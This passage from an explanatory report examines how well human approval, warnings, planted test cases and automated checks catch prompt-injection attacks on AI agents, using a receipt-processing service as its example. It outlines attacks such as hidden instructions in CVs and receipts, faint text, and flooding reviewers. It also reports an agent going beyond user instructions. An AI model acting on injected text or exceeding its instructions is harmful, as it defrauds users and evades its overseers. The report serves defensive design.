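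Systems that track which data is trusted can also reduce requests for approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests on AgentDojo, using the model o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Asking only when a call broke the security policy lowered this to 32.4, and FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planner, needed 18.8. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24.3 per cent for the first agent to 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, which receives the policies in advance and plans around them.

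Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses the email without noticing an injected instruction, the agent will trust that instruction too. The study generously assumes that a person would notice and stop any call that came from an injection.

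### Confirmation and habit

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions is appealing because it doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the model. In 2023, Willison called it the best defence then available, and Trail of Bits also recommends it. But Willison expected it to fail in practice, because people who have to approve everything learn to click "OK" as fast as they can.

Developers' figures suggest he was right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. Some, though, may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. Nearly half of the active command-line users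 had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent for coding work. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model judges each command, blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so combining the two would have blocked 89.6 per cent.

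Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so careful users may do better. The check isn't reliable enough to replace human reviewers everywhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond the user's instructions. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

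Warnings help, but not much. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, such as a recruiting assistant misled by a hidden note in a CV. With a single static notice, 8.6 per cent noticed anything unusual. Persistent reminders raised this to 20 per cent, and alerts that interrupted the task to 25 per cent. Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the alerts made them feel safer. A permanent banner telling reviewers to check receipts carefully could reassure them in the same way.

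Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the visible tests didn't catch. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Receipts are much simpler than code, but the assumed two minutes still has to be long enough for a proper check.

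### When reviewing is the whole job

Most of these participants were trying to finish some other task, so a person employed to examine held receipts might be more careful, but the evidence from medicine and security screening is discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

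Explaining an AI system's recommendation may not stop it from misleading human reviewers. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations based on the image did not significantly reduce this effect.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 per cent. About 1 per cent of the service's held images are malicious. If reviewers caught every malicious image in their queue, an attack would get through only when the detector missed it, about once every 20 days. If they missed 30 per cent of those images, one would get through about every three days. The 30 per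 cent comes from a laboratory task, so it may not apply to receipts, but experience probably wouldn't remove the effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists, airport security officers and novices.

### Text that the reviewer doesn't notice

A reviewer can miss an instruction even when looking at the same pixels the model received. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) attributes this to people looking for prominent things such as buttons and skimming the rest, while an agent processes all the visible text. In its experiment, 38 of 39 participants accepted privacy policies that contained malicious commands. A reviewer could similarly miss an instruction in the small print below the total on a receipt.

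Near-white lettering is even easier to miss. A second, higher-contrast view could expose it, provided the reviewer also sees the original.

Reviewers who are asked whether an image contains an attack soon learn to expect "no", which is the right answer about 99 times in 100. It may be more useful to ask them for the total, which every legible receipt has. The reviewer could type the total and date from the image before seeing the image reader's answer, and the interpreter could compare the two. Typing them first removes the suggestion that misled the radiologists. The comparison can also catch a false answer from the image reader when the reviewer hasn't noticed the instruction that caused it, but it can't catch a forged total.

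Some experimental evidence supports changing the question. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people chose the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether the target was present. The extra misses disappeared, but they returned in another study in which people also had to say whether the chosen item really was the target.

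Some holds do require a yes-or-no judgment, and for these the service could plant known examples in the queue. Many countries require this in airport baggage screening, where software inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image and then tells the screener it was a test. Becker and colleagues studied the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays that all contained one, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the real targets. Later experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

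Planting ten malicious receipts a day would raise the share of malicious examples in the service's queue from about 1 to 10 per cent and take reviewers 20 minutes. The planted receipts would mainly help reviewers catch similar attacks, and the payment system would have to ignore them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better for detection than having two people examine every image, but a second reviewer would double the 3.4 hours of review time.

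Planted examples can also show when a reviewer is getting tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a break, a change of reviewer or retraining when a reviewer misses planted examples. It also suggests watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same.

### Asking before the plan is final

COBRA, the system that attaches limits to each branch of a plan, may prompt the user while it writes the plan, before it opens any untrusted content. It does so if the task needs a security-critical value that the user has neither supplied nor authorised a source for. The user's answer becomes trusted input for that request only. Once the plan is final, untrusted content can't trigger any more questions, so an attacker can't use a receipt to ask the employee for something.

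Zingrillo and colleagues found that COBRA asked for clarification in 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked a necessary value, and in none of 11 where the request was sufficient. For example, when a user wanted an order sent to "the saved delivery address", COBRA asked for the address. When the user specified Warehouse 4 in Rotterdam, COBRA used that address without asking.

A further test covered what happened after the question, with one attempt at each of 11 tasks. A simulated user either supplied the missing value or gave COBRA permission to use the record on file.

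| User's answer | Harmless runs completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| The missing value | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Permission to use the record on file | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

When COBRA had permission to use the record, it stopped safely in all 11 harmless runs without finishing the task. That is a serious limitation, because people would often rather point to a record than type out an address or account number. The receipt plan avoids the problem for account numbers, which a trusted tool already looks up.

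Early questions work well for facts the employee already knows, such as the purpose of a trip or the maximum fare, and one question can cover the whole batch. They can't settle anything that appears only on a receipt, and the test with 11 tasks doesn't show how people would behave if they had to answer COBRA's questions every day. Employees might start pasting in values from a claimant's email, which the planner would treat as trusted.

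### Choosing what people review

The finance office with 40 receipts a week could examine all of them in 80 minutes, which may be the simplest choice. The large service can't examine every case, so it has to decide which ones a person should review.

Reviewing by value at risk suits payments, because the maximum loss from a wrong payment is known. It doesn't suit messages that could contain private data, since a one-line email can leak a bank account number. For those, the service should decide whether to require review based on the recipient and the kind of data. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common version of this approach, in which an agent runs without interruption until it reaches a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action.

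Random sampling covers payments below the review limit. Examining 1 per cent of the roughly 9,900 images the service doesn't hold would add 3.3 hours of work a day. This is a good way to find common mistakes, because if the image reader misread 1 per cent of totals, the sample would include about one misread total a day. Sampling is very poor at finding rare attacks. The detector misses only one every 20 days, so the sample would include one about every five and a half years. Sampling may also deter repeated fraud. If a claimant sends 20 forged receipts, the chance that at least one is sampled is 18 per cent with a 1 per cent sample and 64 per cent with a 5 per cent sample. The reviewer would still need outside evidence to recognise a good forgery.

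Batch review suits repayments that can wait until the end of the week. It lets the employee compare claims, and ten taxi receipts with the same handwriting or consecutive numbers look much more suspicious together than one at a time. A button that approves the whole list is dangerous, so the screen could instead put the largest and most unusual claims first and require a separate decision on each of those.

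The system needs a default for when no reviewer responds. Automatic approval would let an attacker get a request through by waiting. Automatic refusal after a time limit suits requests that the sender can easily repeat, and the office could return an expired claim with a neutral request to submit it again. Claude Code follows a similar rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or shuts down if it is running without one. But an attacker could also exploit automatic refusal by sending 1,000 images that set off the detector, which would add 33 hours of review and cause genuine claims to expire in the queue. Limiting submissions from each sender makes this harder.

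Making an action reversible can remove the need to wait for human review. Claude Code edits files inside a project without a separate check, because version control lets the user review the changes and undo them. The receipt assistant gets much the same benefit by preparing repayments during the week and sending them on Friday, because an employee can cancel them until then. A completed bank transfer is much harder to reverse, and an email containing other claimants' bank details can't be taken back.
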